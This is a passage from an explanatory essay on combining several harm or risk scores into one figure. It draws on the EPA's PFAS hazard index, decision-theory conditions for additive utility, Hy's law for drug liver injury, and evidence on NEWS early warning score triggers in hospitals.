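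Both experiments are strong evidence that chemicals that act on the body in the same way have additive effects, but not that mixtures are usually worse than additive. In the late 1990s, researchers reported that pairs of estrogenic pesticides greatly amplified each other's effects, but withdrew the results because of problems reproducing them, as Brian and colleagues recount. The yolk protein is also a marker, not a harm in itself. Other research has linked it to damage in fish but has not established that one causes the other.

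### The hazard index

Regulators rarely know the full response curve of every chemical in a mixture, but they often have a safe level for each. The hazard index applies concentration addition to those levels. It divides each measured concentration by the chemical's own safe level and adds up the ratios:

hazard index = c₁/L₁ + c₂/L₂ + … + cₙ/Lₙ

An index above 1 means the mixture exceeds the level of concern. One chemical at its safe level gives an index of 1, and so do four chemicals each at a quarter of theirs.

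The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted such an index for drinking water in April 2024. The agency's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) covers six per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), long-lasting industrial chemicals used in stain-resistant products and some firefighting foams. Five of the six have individual limits. The hazard index applies to mixtures of two or more of PFHxS, PFNA, HFPO-DA and PFBS. A water supply has to meet the individual limits and the index separately, as in a scoring system that uses single limits alongside a composite score.

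A guide for water utilities, EPA's *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances Hazard Index* (2024), works through the following sample, with concentrations in parts per trillion.

| Substance | Measured | Safe level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFPO-DA | 5.5 | 10 | 0.55 |
| PFHxS | 4.2 | 10 | 0.42 |
| PFNA | 4.1 | 10 | 0.41 |
| PFBS | 20 | 2,000 | 0.01 |
| Hazard index | | | 1.39 |

No substance is much above half of its safe level, but the four ratios add up to an index of 1.39, well above 1. Their average is 0.35. Testing for a fifth substance and finding none of it would lower the average to 0.28 and leave the index unchanged.

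This sample alone doesn't put the utility in violation, because compliance depends on the average index over four quarters. In the guide's example, the other three quarters have values of 1.72, 1.35 and 0.89, which gives an annual average of 1.34. The rule rounds this to one significant digit, giving 1, and the utility complies because the result is not above 1. In practice, a violation starts at an annual average of 1.5.

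The rule therefore adds across substances and averages over time. Adding makes sense because each of the four substances contributes separately to one person's exposure, so their number matters. Averaging makes sense because the quarterly samples are repeated readings of the same water supply and the safe levels refer to lifetime exposure, so one bad quarter matters less than the long-run average.

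Small contributions can still drop out of the index, because a utility calculating compliance must count as zero any reading below the level that laboratories can reliably quantify. In another of the guide's examples, this lowers a quarterly index from 0.97 to 0.42. If the readings for all four substances were just below the cut-off, they would add up to an index of about 1.2 but be counted as zero. The guide does require utilities to use the actual readings when working out how often to test, and an index of 0.5 or more in the initial samples means testing every quarter.

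The future of the index is uncertain. According to the timeline in *PFAS in Drinking Water*, from Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA asked a federal appeals court in September 2025 to strike down the index and the individual limits for three of its four substances. In January 2026 the court refused to do so without a full hearing, and in March it refused to set that part of the case aside. In May EPA proposed to repeal the provisions itself. The court heard oral arguments on 18 September. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that the repeal was still not final on 21 November. The index therefore remains in the regulations, although utilities don't have to meet it until April 2029.

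The proposed repeal concerns procedure, not whether the chemicals' effects add up. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) argues that the law requires the agency to decide that a substance needs regulating before it proposes a limit, and to take public comment on each step separately. In 2023 the agency proposed the decision and the limit at the same time.

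### Do chemicals that act differently add up?

Critics raised the scientific objection to the index earlier, in comments on the 2023 proposal. The four safe levels are based on different kinds of harm. For HFPO-DA, the most sensitive known effect is liver damage in mice, and for PFNA it is slower development in young animals. The level for PFHxS is based on changes in the thyroid glands of rats, and the level for PFBS on low thyroid hormone in newborn mice. Critics argued that half of a safe dose for the liver and half of a safe dose for the thyroid don't add up to a full safe dose for either organ. Some wanted a separate index for each organ, and others wanted EPA to add only chemicals that share a biological mechanism.

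In the sample above, grouping the substances by their most sensitive effect gives 0.55 for the liver, 0.41 for development and 0.43 for the thyroid, all far below 1. But this grouping is too lenient because it ignores other effects, such as any harm that HFPO-DA does to the thyroid. A proper thyroid index would include all four substances, each divided by its own safe level for the thyroid. These levels can't be lower than the overall safe levels, which already reflect the most sensitive effect. The thyroid index for this sample is therefore between 0.43 and 1.39, and narrowing that range would require data that may not exist for every substance.

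EPA replied that the four substances share many effects even though their most sensitive effects differ. Studies link all four to changes in blood fats, development, the immune system, hormones and the blood. The agency also argued that the substances don't need to share a mechanism, since chemicals can damage the same organ by different routes. Its scientific advisers agreed and called additivity an assumption that "typically does not underestimate the toxicity of a mixture". EPA cited a 2021 review by Martin and colleagues of more than 1,200 mixture studies, which found little evidence that chemicals amplify or weaken one another's effects and recommended dose addition as the default.

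This is a good defence of the index as a cautious rule, since the law requires a goal with no expected health effects and an adequate margin of safety. It is weaker evidence that an index of 1.39 accurately measures the danger of that water. The advisers noted open questions about how PFAS interact, and some critics thought there were too few studies of PFAS mixtures to answer them.

The ratios also depend on judgements about uncertainty. EPA's safe levels for HFPO-DA and PFHxS include a safety factor of 3,000, the highest its guidelines allow, to cover gaps in the evidence. For PFBS, Washington State started from the same tolerable daily dose as EPA but set a level of 345 parts per trillion instead of 2,000, because it assumed the water intake of infants rather than women of childbearing age. Water with 500 parts per trillion of PFBS would add 0.25 to an index that uses EPA's level and 1.45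 to one that uses Washington's. An index of 2 doesn't mean twice the harm of an index of 1, or even that anyone will become ill.

The hazard index would be an extremely strict rule if applied to dimension scores. With five dimensions and a limit of 0.7 on each, the ratios add up to 1 when the scores total 0.7, which is a composite of only 0.14. Even a case with five scores of 0.15 would be flagged. If scores are independent and evenly spread below their limits, as assumed earlier, the index would flag 99 per cent of the cases that pass the limits. That would be right for five doses of similar poisons, but for harms as different as a loss of privacy and a loss of money, someone would first have to show that they add up.

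## When is a weighted sum the right formula for harm?

Toxicologists can test whether the effects of two poisons add up by giving both to the same fish. No such experiment exists for a loss of privacy and a loss of money, because the size of the combined harm depends partly on what people care about. Decision theorists therefore ask what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a weighted sum to represent them.

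### What a weighted sum assumes

In a weighted sum, raising one dimension score by 0.3 adds 0.3 times its weight to the composite score, whatever the other scores are. Harm doesn't always add up this way. Someone who loses the sight of one eye can usually still read and recognise faces, but someone who then loses the other can't. Losing the sight of the left eye is therefore far worse if the right one is already blind, yet a sum adds the same amount either way. A sum can also overstate harm, since a flood does little further damage to a house that has just burned down.

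A composite score also assumes that harm on each dimension rises in proportion to the score, but this is easier to correct. If a score of 0.6 represents only a third of the harm of a score of 1, the assessor can convert it to 0.33 before adding. Converting each score separately cannot, however, account for a harm that adds more when another is present.

Decision theorists usually write about utility, a number for how good an outcome is. A person who follows expected utility theory prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. Harm is the same scale reversed, running here from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst case, so the best gamble is the one with the lowest expected harm.

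### Ranking harms that are certain

A sum can rank known outcomes correctly only if the trade-off between any two harms doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls this preferential independence.

Suppose an assessor of medical software considers a privacy score of 0.6 and a financial score of 0.2 as bad as a privacy score of 0.4 and a financial score of 0.5 when the risk of injury is zero. Preferential independence requires these pairs to be equally bad when the risk of injury is 0.9 too. The assessor might reasonably consider the second pair worse in that case, because injured patients may need their savings more than healthy ones do.

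If at least three dimensions matter and every pair passes this test, some sum ranks all the outcomes correctly. The economist Gerard Debreu proved a general result of this kind, for preferences without sudden jumps, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). Economists had already found versions of it for consumer goods. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace the idea to Paul Samuelson's 1940 doctoral dissertation and to a paper that Sono published in Japanese in 1943, which was little known elsewhere until its translation in 1961. They also explain that the test is weaker with only two dimensions, because holding one score constant leaves a single score to compare. The test then establishes little more than that a higher score is worse.

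The theorem guarantees that some sum works, but the assessor may first have to convert every score to a different scale, so a weighted average of the original scores may not work.

### The gamble test

Most risk assessments concern harms that may or may not happen. *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973) points out that a sum can rank outcomes correctly when they are sure to happen but fail when they are uncertain. The reason is easiest to see in a choice between two gambles.

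Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone suffers a serious illness, loses their savings, both, or neither. In the "together" gamble, heads brings both harms and tails brings neither. In the "apart" gamble, heads brings only the illness and tails brings only the loss of savings. Each harm has a 50 per cent chance in both gambles. If the harms have weights w₁ and w₂, the expected harm is (w₁ + w₂)/2 in both gambles, so anyone whose view of harm fits a weighted sum must be indifferent between the two.

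Additive independence means being indifferent in every comparison of this kind. Preferences then depend only on the separate probabilities of each harm, not on which harms occur together. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Peter Fishburn defined independence through indifference between pairs of gambles and proved that it makes utility additive. He also observed that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence for their validity, often implicitly.

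The condition a composite must meet depends on whether its scores describe known outcomes or chances of harm. An assessor comparing past accidents or measured levels of pollution only has to rank known outcomes, so preferential independence is enough. This is still true if the assessor applies a threshold, which only divides the ranking into two groups. But if the scores are chances of harm, as they often are in a risk assessment, the composite is the same whether the harms would occur together or separately. Using it to make decisions then requires additive independence, which is much harder to satisfy.

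### Is it worse when harms arrive together?

Someone who prefers the apart gamble is averse to harms arriving together. If H stands for harm and the harm of "neither" is zero, this preference means that

H(both) > H(illness alone) + H(loss of savings alone)

Scott Richard described this as a new type of risk aversion in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (1975). It can arise only when more than one attribute matters, and he showed that additive utility functions don't have it. In *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking* (2006), Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger call it "correlation aversion" and trace the idea to a 1952 paper by Bruno de Finetti. They prove that a person has this preference at all levels of health and wealth exactly when better health never raises the value of extra money. In their model, such a person saves more when expecting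 to fall ill, even though the money can't buy better health.

People have this aversion mainly because they use what they have left to cope with what they have lost. Savings make an illness easier to bear, and a healthy person can earn back lost savings, but someone who loses both has neither remedy. The same reasoning applies to a company that can handle a lawsuit or a factory fire but not both in the same month.

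Preferring the together gamble is also reasonable if money is worth less to someone too ill to enjoy it. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example in which health with wealth has a utility of 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0. Starting from having both, losing wealth lowers utility by 3 and losing health lowers it by 4, but losing both lowers it by only 5. The together gamble has an expected utility of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the apart gamble.

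The together gamble also offers a 50 per cent chance of avoiding both harms. This matters most when one harm alone would be ruinous. A pilot who would lose their licence after either of two diagnoses has good reason to prefer a 50 per cent chance of both to the certainty of one.

Aversion is also harder to justify when the harms fall on different people. If a data leak exposes customers and a machine injures an employee, the injury doesn't make the customers worse off. An assessor who wants to treat profile C as worse than its average therefore needs to know whether its three moderate risks threaten the same people.

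Eeckhoudt and colleagues take no position on which preference is more rational, and the evidence they cite is mixed. In 1990, Viscusi and Evans analysed data on workplace injuries and found that good health made money more valuable, which contradicts correlation aversion. A year later, they looked only at minor injuries and almost always found the opposite. People may therefore be averse to combinations of small harms but not of large ones, so one formula might not fit harms of every size.

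### A formula for harms that interact

Keeney gives conditions under which a simple formula can describe the interaction. The trade-offs between harms have to satisfy preferential independence. At least one harm must also have utility independence, which means that preferences between gambles on that harm alone don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, someone who would accept a certain privacy score of 0.4 to avoid a coin toss between 0 and 1 has to make the same choice when they are ill. With three or more dimensions, the harm function is then either a sum or

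1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

U is the total harm and uᵢ is the harm on dimension i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant kᵢ is the total harm when dimension i is at its worst and all the others are at zero. K measures the interaction. For two harms, multiplying out gives

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂

If K is positive, the last term adds extra harm when both are present. If K is negative, it subtracts some.

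The constants kᵢ determine K, because U has to be 1 when every harm is at its worst, so 1 + K must equal the product of all the terms (1 + Kkᵢ). If the constants add up to less than 1, K is positive and the harms are worse together than their sum. If they add up to exactly 1, the formula is additive, and if they add up to more than 1, K is between −1 and 0.

Take three harms that each have a total harm of 0.2 alone, when the worst of all three is 1. K has to satisfy

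1 + K = (1 + 0.2K)³

Expanding the cube and dividing by K leaves K² + 15K − 50 = 0, which gives K ≈ 2.81. If all three harms are at 0.6, each bracket in the formula is 1 + 2.81 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.337. The total harm is (1.337³ − 1)/2.81, or about 0.49.

| Case | Multiplicative formula | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|
| One harm at its worst | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Three harms at 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Three harms at 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
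| Two harms at their worst | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Three harms at their worst | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three harms at 0.6 are about 2.5 times as bad as one harm at its worst under the multiplicative formula, but only 1.8 times as bad under the sum. The formulas also rank the first two cases differently, although the gap is small.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. An assessor who converted each score to log(1 + Kkᵢuᵢ) could therefore rank known outcomes perfectly by adding, consistent with the theorem about preferential independence. But averaging these sums can misrank gambles. One harm at its worst converts to 0.45 and two convert to 0.89, so the together and apart gambles both have an average converted total of about 0.45, although their expected harms are 0.26 and 0.20 respectively.

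Suppose that each of the five harms alone would produce a total harm of 0.1, which makes K about 3.5. Profile A then has a total harm of 0.15, B has 0.46 and C has 0.28. C is 1.9 times as harmful as A, up from 1.7 times under the plain average, and 62 per cent as harmful as B, down from 72 per cent. It falls relative to B because B has five moderate harms that aggravate one another and C has only three. Aversion to joint harms therefore strengthens the case for acting on C when the alternative is one severe risk, but it doesn't bring C closer to B.

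Both formulas rate C as worse than A, but only A triggers action, because it crosses the limit on a single risk. If that limit exists to cap total harm, stopping A and passing C is inconsistent. But the limit might have another purpose, such as enforcing a law that forbids severe privacy violations regardless of the other risks.

Assessors can check the conditions for the multiplicative formula by asking about two harms at a time, or about gambles on one. Keeney tried this with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to balance running short of blood against letting it pass its legal expiry date. She had no formal scientific training, but her answers satisfied utility independence, and the resulting function seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

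Because K has the same sign for every pair of harms, the formula can't describe a case where two harms aggravate each other while two others overlap. A more flexible version, the multilinear form, has a separate constant for every combination of dimensions. Yntema and Klem used it to model how safely pilots could land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. These factors plausibly interact, since a pilot in poor visibility may need fuel for a second approach. According to Keeney, they built a separate function for each of twenty US Air Force pilots, compared its results with the pilot's choices in forty pairs of situations, and found the match satisfactory. The multilinear form needs eight constants for three factors and 1,024 for ten, so larger problems call for a compromise such as the Choquet integral, which can limit the interactions to pairs.

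### When harms overlap

A sum overstates the total when one harm leaves less for the others to damage. Suppose the same medical record could become public in three ways, each of which would alone cause a harm of 0.6 at its worst, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible case. The three constants add up to 1.8, and solving for K gives about −0.90. If each harm is at 0.6 of its own maximum, each alone would cause a harm of 0.36, and adding them gives 1.08, which is more than the worst possible case. The multiplicative formula gives 0.77.

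Giving the three harms equal weights that add up to 1 keeps the total below 1, but the weighted sum still makes three moderate harms 1.8 times as bad as one severe harm. With this much overlap, the right figure is about 1.3. A composite with a low threshold would then stop too many cases with several moderate scores.

In the extreme case, any one harm at its worst is as bad as all of them together. Every kᵢ is then 1 and K is −1, and the formula has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent harms occurs. This version suits cases like the pilot's licence, where a second diagnosis changes nothing.

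### Two liver tests

Drug safety has a well-known example of an interaction that doctors can observe. Damaged liver cells release enzymes called aminotransferases into the blood, so a raised level is a sign of injury. A healthy liver removes bilirubin, a yellow waste product that causes jaundice when it builds up.

Neither an aminotransferase test nor a bilirubin test is very informative by itself. Tacrine, an early drug for Alzheimer's disease, raised aminotransferases to more than three times the upper limit of normal in about a quarter of patients, but severe liver injury was rare. Raised bilirubin alone is common in people with Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited condition. The combination is much more worrying, because it suggests that a drug has damaged too many liver cells for the liver to do its work. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that 10 to 50 per cent of patients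 with jaundice from this kind of injury died.

Drug regulators call this Hy's law, after Hyman Zimmerman. The US Food and Drug Administration set out the law's criteria in 2009 guidance. A patient meets them if aminotransferases are at least three times the upper limit of normal and bilirubin is more than twice its upper limit, with no sign of blocked bile flow and no other explanation, such as viral hepatitis. The agency regards one such patient in a drug's trials as worrying and two as highly predictive of severe liver injury in wider use.

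Two large sets of records support the rule. In 2005, Björnsson and Olsson examined Swedish reports of jaundice caused by drugs and found that 12.7 per cent of patients with liver-cell injury died or needed a transplant. Andrade and colleagues found a rate of 11.7 per cent in a Spanish registry the same year. Doctors may be more likely to report severe cases, so the true risk could be lower, but it is still far above the risk from a raised enzyme level alone.

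The same guidance combines a single limit with a joint rule. It suggests stopping the drug if aminotransferases exceed eight times the upper limit, or if they exceed three times the limit while bilirubin exceeds twice its own. A weighted sum of the raw test results can't replace the joint rule. Consider three patients, with results as multiples of the upper limit:

| Patient | Aminotransferases | Bilirubin | Should the joint rule apply? |
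|---|---|---|---|
| Both moderately raised | 3.1 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Enzymes only | 7 | 1 | No |
| Gilbert's syndrome | 1 | 3 | No |

No pair of weights gives the patient with two raised results a higher score than both the patient with only raised enzymes and the patient with Gilbert's syndrome. Scoring above the first requires the weight on bilirubin to be more than 3.5 times the weight on aminotransferases, and scoring above the second requires it to be less than 2.3 times that weight.

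An assessor could avoid this problem by scoring each result 1 if it exceeds its threshold and 0 if it doesn't, then acting when the total is 2. The total leads to the right decision, but it measures danger poorly because one raised result counts as half as dangerous as two.

Hy's law concerns two signs of the same injury rather than two separate harms. It is good evidence that moderate readings can mean much more together than separately, but it doesn't show whether losing privacy makes losing money worse.

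### How well a sum can approximate an interaction

Defenders of weighted sums can accept all of this and still argue that the errors are usually small. Winterfeldt and Fischer write that additive models approximate others rather well when utility either only rises or only falls as each attribute increases. Keeney also thinks additive and multiplicative formulas may be good approximations when their assumptions don't hold exactly. Simple linear scores have a good record in prediction too.

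The example with K = 2.81 supports this defence. If the three harms are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, the best-fitting sum accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in total harm. For three harms at 0.6, the sum gives 0.49, the same as the multiplicative formula. Its largest errors are at the ends of the scale, where it gives 0.88 instead of 1 for the worst case and −0.10 instead of 0 for no harm. An assessor who only needs to separate bad cases from mild ones would lose little accuracy by using a sum.

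The approximation is much worse when harm comes almost entirely from a rare combination of signs. Suppose two signs each appear independently in 5 per cent of cases, and only cases with both are dangerous. The best-fitting sum then accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in danger. Most of the cases with raised scores have just one sign and are harmless.

A sum also fails when the scores are chances of harm and the harms share a cause. Suppose each of the three harms in the example with K = 2.81 has a 5 per cent chance of occurring at its worst level. If the harms are independent, the expected harm is 0.031. If one event would cause all three, the expected harm is 0.050, about 60 per cent higher. A weighted sum of the three chances is the same in both cases, so changing the weights cannot correct the error.

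## Do many moderate signs predict trouble better than one severe sign?

Hospitals are among the few places where researchers can test whether a points total predicts trouble better than a limit on single signs. Nurses measure vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure several times a day, and records show which patients died, had a cardiac arrest or needed intensive care in the following 24 hours.

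### How the National Early Warning Score works

The Royal College of Physicians, a London-based professional body for doctors, introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012. British hospitals had been using many different scores, so staff who changed hospitals often had to learn a new one. In the revised version, NEWS2, staff record seven observations (Royal College of Physicians, 2017): breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature, level of consciousness and whether the patient needs supplemental oxygen. Supplemental oxygen adds 2 points, and every other observation scores from 0 to 3 depending on how far it is from normal.

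The original version called for an urgent review by a doctor if the total reached 5 or if any single observation scored 3. Suppose a patient breathes 22 times a minute (2 points) and has a pulse of 100, a temperature of 38.5 °C and an oxygen saturation of 95 per cent (1 point each). None of these is alarming alone, but the total is 5, so the patient needs a review. Another patient who breathes 26 times a minute and is otherwise normal has a total of only 3, but also needs a review because all three points come from one observation.

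Because the list of observations is fixed, the total is a composite score on another scale. Dividing each observation's points by their maximum gives dimension scores from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.10 for supplemental oxygen and 0.15 for each of the other six observations, and the composite is the total divided by 20. A total of 5 is therefore a composite threshold of 0.25. A single observation contributes at most 0.15, so it can't reach that threshold alone. The single-3 trigger sets a separate limit on each observation, which prevents low scores elsewhere from masking a severe one.

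### The Portsmouth records

A group of clinicians agreed on the single-3 trigger as a practical precaution. NEWS is a slightly modified version of an older score, ViEWS, whose designers wanted the total to predict death within 24 hours. They did not choose the points so that a 3 on one sign would mean more danger than a 2 on one sign and a 1 on another.

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, compared the risk from several moderate signs with the risk from one severe sign. They used 942,887 complete sets of observations from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth, and checked whether a death, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned admission to intensive care followed each set within 24 hours. The records suited this comparison because the hospital then required staff to call for help only at a total score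 of 6 or more. Its rules therefore did not give patients with a score of 3 on a single vital sign extra attention that could have changed their outcomes.

Sicker patients have more sets of observations, so counting every set would give them too much influence. The researchers therefore picked one set at random from each stay, calculated the risks and repeated this 10,000 times.

The risk roughly doubled with each extra point. Compared with a total of 5, the odds of a bad outcome were 0.26 times as high for a total of 3 from a single sign, and 0.53 times as high for a total of 4 that included a single 3. If every point exactly doubled the odds, these ratios would be 0.25 and 0.50. A single 3 therefore seems to add about as much risk as its three points would predict. Patients with a single 3 had a somewhat higher risk than patients with the same total and no 3, but the difference was not statistically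 significant.

A total of 4 made up of smaller scores also carried a higher estimated risk than a total of 3 from one sign, although this difference was not significant either. The 2012 rule would have guaranteed a doctor's review only for the patient with the single 3.

The single-3 trigger would also have created a lot of work. With a total of 5 as the only trigger, the hospital would have had 220 escalations a day and detected 2.99 bad outcomes a day, or 93.6 per cent of them. Adding the single-3 trigger would have raised escalations by 40 per cent, to 307 a day, and detected outcomes by 3 per cent, to 3.08 a day, or 96.3 per cent of all bad outcomes. There would have been about 74 escalations per detected outcome with the total alone, and roughly 1,000 more for each additional outcome detected by adding the single-3 trigger. The paper averages over 488 days although its dates span only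 about 400, so the daily figures may be too low, but the ratios would not change.

### Reasons for caution

This is strong evidence about one hospital's records, but a single 3 may look safer in them than it is. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one very abnormal sign is more likely to worry them than several slightly abnormal ones. The right treatment is also easier to find when the problem is in one organ. If patients with a single 3 got help earlier, fewer would have died. Jarvis and colleagues raise this possibility, but they had no data on treatment to test it.

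The authors also had commercial interests in VitalPAC, the software that nurses used to record the observations. Several worked for the hospital, which received royalties from the software, and two authors and the wives of two others held shares in the company that developed it with the hospital. ViEWS, the forerunner of NEWS, is short for "VitalPAC Early Warning Score", so a good result for the total also reflected well on the software.

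The one exception to the main result was a temperature of 35.0 °C or lower, which scores 3 and carried a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total score of 5. Such low temperatures were rare.

Breathing rates of 25 and 45 a minute both score 3, so a 3 isn't always very severe, and the study doesn't show that a severe sign is harmless when everything else is normal. Jarvis and colleagues suggest setting separate limits for individual signs at more extreme values, perhaps where the risk matches that of a total score of 5. An extreme value in one sign and a high total would then trigger the same response at about the same level of risk.

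### Why doctors kept the single-sign trigger

The clinical argument is that one failing function can kill. Very low blood pressure may mean that a patient is about to die, even if their temperature and pulse are normal. The group that developed NEWS worried that staff would ignore an extreme value if the total score was too low to trigger a response.

NEWS2 kept the trigger but made it less urgent. The Royal College of Physicians justified the change by citing the 40 per cent increase in workload and the 3 per cent gain in detection. Its chart *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) rates a single 3 as "low–medium" risk and a total of 5 or 6 as "medium". Under another chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a nurse who finds a single 3 informs the patient's medical team, who review the patient and decide whether to escalate. At a total of 5, the nurse must inform the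 team immediately and request an urgent assessment. Nurses must repeat observations at least every hour in both cases, so the change probably saves more time for doctors than for nurses.

English guidance on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also kept a role for the single 3, although a 2022 statement by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges had not supported using it systematically to escalate care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) reports in *Rationale and impact* that its committee decided from clinical experience, "despite the lack of evidence", that a single 3 is an important red flag for organ damage. NICE now tells clinicians to raise the patient's risk level by at least one step if a medical review finds that the infection probably caused the 3. A consultation draft from June 2026, *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over*, still combines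 a single 3 with a medical review.

This is a sensible way to use a weak warning sign. A fast pulse might come from pain, anxiety or internal bleeding, and a doctor at the bedside can often tell which, though the check takes up the doctor's time.

### Forty-four sets of single-sign criteria

In some hospitals, especially in the United States and Australia, staff call a medical emergency team if any one sign passes an extreme limit, such as a pulse below 40 or above 120, or if they are worried about the patient. These hospitals don't use a total score.

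In *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria* (2016), Smith, Prytherch and colleagues tested 44 sets of such limits against NEWS, using 2,245,778 sets of observations from 103,998 later admissions to the Portsmouth hospital and the same three outcomes. Given a random set of observations that preceded a bad outcome and a random set that did not, NEWS gives the first a higher total about 88 per cent of the time.

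A NEWS total of 7 or more identified 44.5 per cent of the observation sets that preceded a bad outcome and correctly left 97.4 per cent of the other sets unflagged. The single-sign criteria identified between 19.6 and 71.2 per cent, and all those that identified more than 44.5 per cent also raised more false alarms. When Smith and colleagues varied the NEWS threshold, the total offered a better balance of detection and false alarms than any of the 44 alternatives.

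A total also has the advantage of grading each sign, which is separate from adding the signs together. It distinguishes a pulse of 95 from one of 125, while a single-sign rule only registers whether the pulse has passed the limit. NEWS also performs unusually well for an early warning score. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, a 2025 review, cites an evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or beat 36 other early warning scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. Single-sign criteria might do better against a less carefully designed total.

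The two Portsmouth studies share many authors, so results from elsewhere matter. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* examined records from California and Illinois. Among patients with suspected infection, NEWS was the best of five systems at predicting death in hospital, and at predicting either death or transfer to intensive care. The systems it outperformed included Between the Flags, an Australian scheme based on single signs.

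A study in Oslo found a smaller advantage. Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues (2020), in *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, studied 1,586 emergency patients whom staff had already placed in the two most urgent groups. The hospital's single-sign limits, such as more than 40 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 85 per cent, were much more extreme than the values that score 3 for a single sign in NEWS2. NEWS2 totals of 5 or more predicted death better than these limits did, but not admission to intensive care or the need for critical care in the emergency department.

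The Oslo result fits the suggestion that single limits should be more extreme. However, staff used the same single-sign criteria to decide which patients a resuscitation team should see. This may have made critical care more likely for patients who met them, which would make the single limits look more predictive than they are.

### False alarms in newer studies

Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, studied the same workload question in Birmingham, using the first NEWS2 score of each day in hospital. Of 258,678 scores, only 580 preceded a death or an admission to intensive care within 24 hours. Alerting at a total of 5 or more produced 13,793 alerts and caught 268 of the 580. Adding the single-3 trigger increased alerts to 21,833 and the number caught to 288.

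In the same data, lowering the threshold for the total score from 5 to 4, without a single-3 trigger, would have produced 26,484 alerts and caught 318 outcomes. That is about 254 extra alerts for each extra outcome, compared with 402 for the single-3 trigger. The trigger's figure is based on only 20 extra outcomes, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Still, a hospital that can handle more alerts should at least consider lowering the threshold before it adds a single-3 trigger.

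Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, studied 3,990 patients in a Sheffield emergency department. They used need for urgent treatment as the outcome, rather than death, and experts judged that 164 patients had needed it. A total score of 5 or more identified 85 of them, with 245 false alarms. Also flagging patients who scored 3 on any single measure raised the number identified to 98 and the false alarms to 428.

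| Study | Setting | Alerts per case caught, total of 5 only | Extra alerts per extra case, single 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues | Hospital wards | 74 | About 1,000 |
| Pankhurst and colleagues | Hospital wards | 51 | 402 |
| Goodacre and colleagues | Emergency department | 4 | 15 |

In all three studies, the extra alerts predicted trouble much less often than alerts from the total score did. But the trigger may well be worthwhile in an emergency department, where about 7 per cent of the additional patients it flagged needed urgent treatment. On the Birmingham wards, only 0.25 per cent of the additional alerts preceded a death or an admission to intensive care.

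The Birmingham study also suggests that earlier figures make early warning scores look more useful than they are. Pankhurst and colleagues left out scores from patients whom doctors had decided not to resuscitate, whereas Smith and colleagues had included such patients. Of 1,076 deaths outside intensive care, 943 were in this group, and an alarm can do little to prevent a death that doctors already expect. In the remaining patients, a total score of 5 identified fewer than half of the outcomes.

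An accurate prediction helps only if staff can act on it. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (Torvik, Nymo and colleagues, 2025) notes that neither systematic reviews nor randomised trials have found a clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores.

### Emergencies that a total misses

Torvik and colleagues looked back at 264 unplanned transfers to intensive care in a Norwegian hospital in 2019. In 100 of them, or 38 per cent, the patient's total had stayed below 5 for the previous 24 hours. How often this happened depended on the illness:

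| Reason for transfer | Transfers | Total stayed below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 75 | 11 |
| Sepsis | 41 | 7 |
| Arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm) | 25 | 13 |
| Internal bleeding | 19 | 13 |
| Kidney or electrolyte problems | 17 | 13 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (such as a heart attack) | 15 | 13 |

Sepsis disturbs the whole body, so it tends to change several signs at once. A heart attack can be just as dangerous while changing few of them. Composite scores are meant to catch illnesses that affect many signs, and they work best for those illnesses.

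A high total can come from a single problem. A patient whose lungs are failing can score 3 for breathing rate, 3 for oxygen saturation and 2 for supplemental oxygen, for a total of 8. This overlap would be double counting if the points were meant to measure separate harms, but it may be useful in a score that predicts death because it gives lung failure more weight.

Adding a single-sign trigger still leaves some emergencies undetected. In Sheffield, 66 of the 164 patients who needed urgent treatment reached neither a total score of 5 nor a score of 3 on any single sign. Neither trigger can detect a danger that the observations don't measure. For example, a patient with an open fracture may need antibiotics quickly but have normal vital signs.

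### Counting adversities and signs of wear

Researchers in other fields have also found that the number of problems predicts trouble. They usually mark each risk factor as present or absent and count the ones present.

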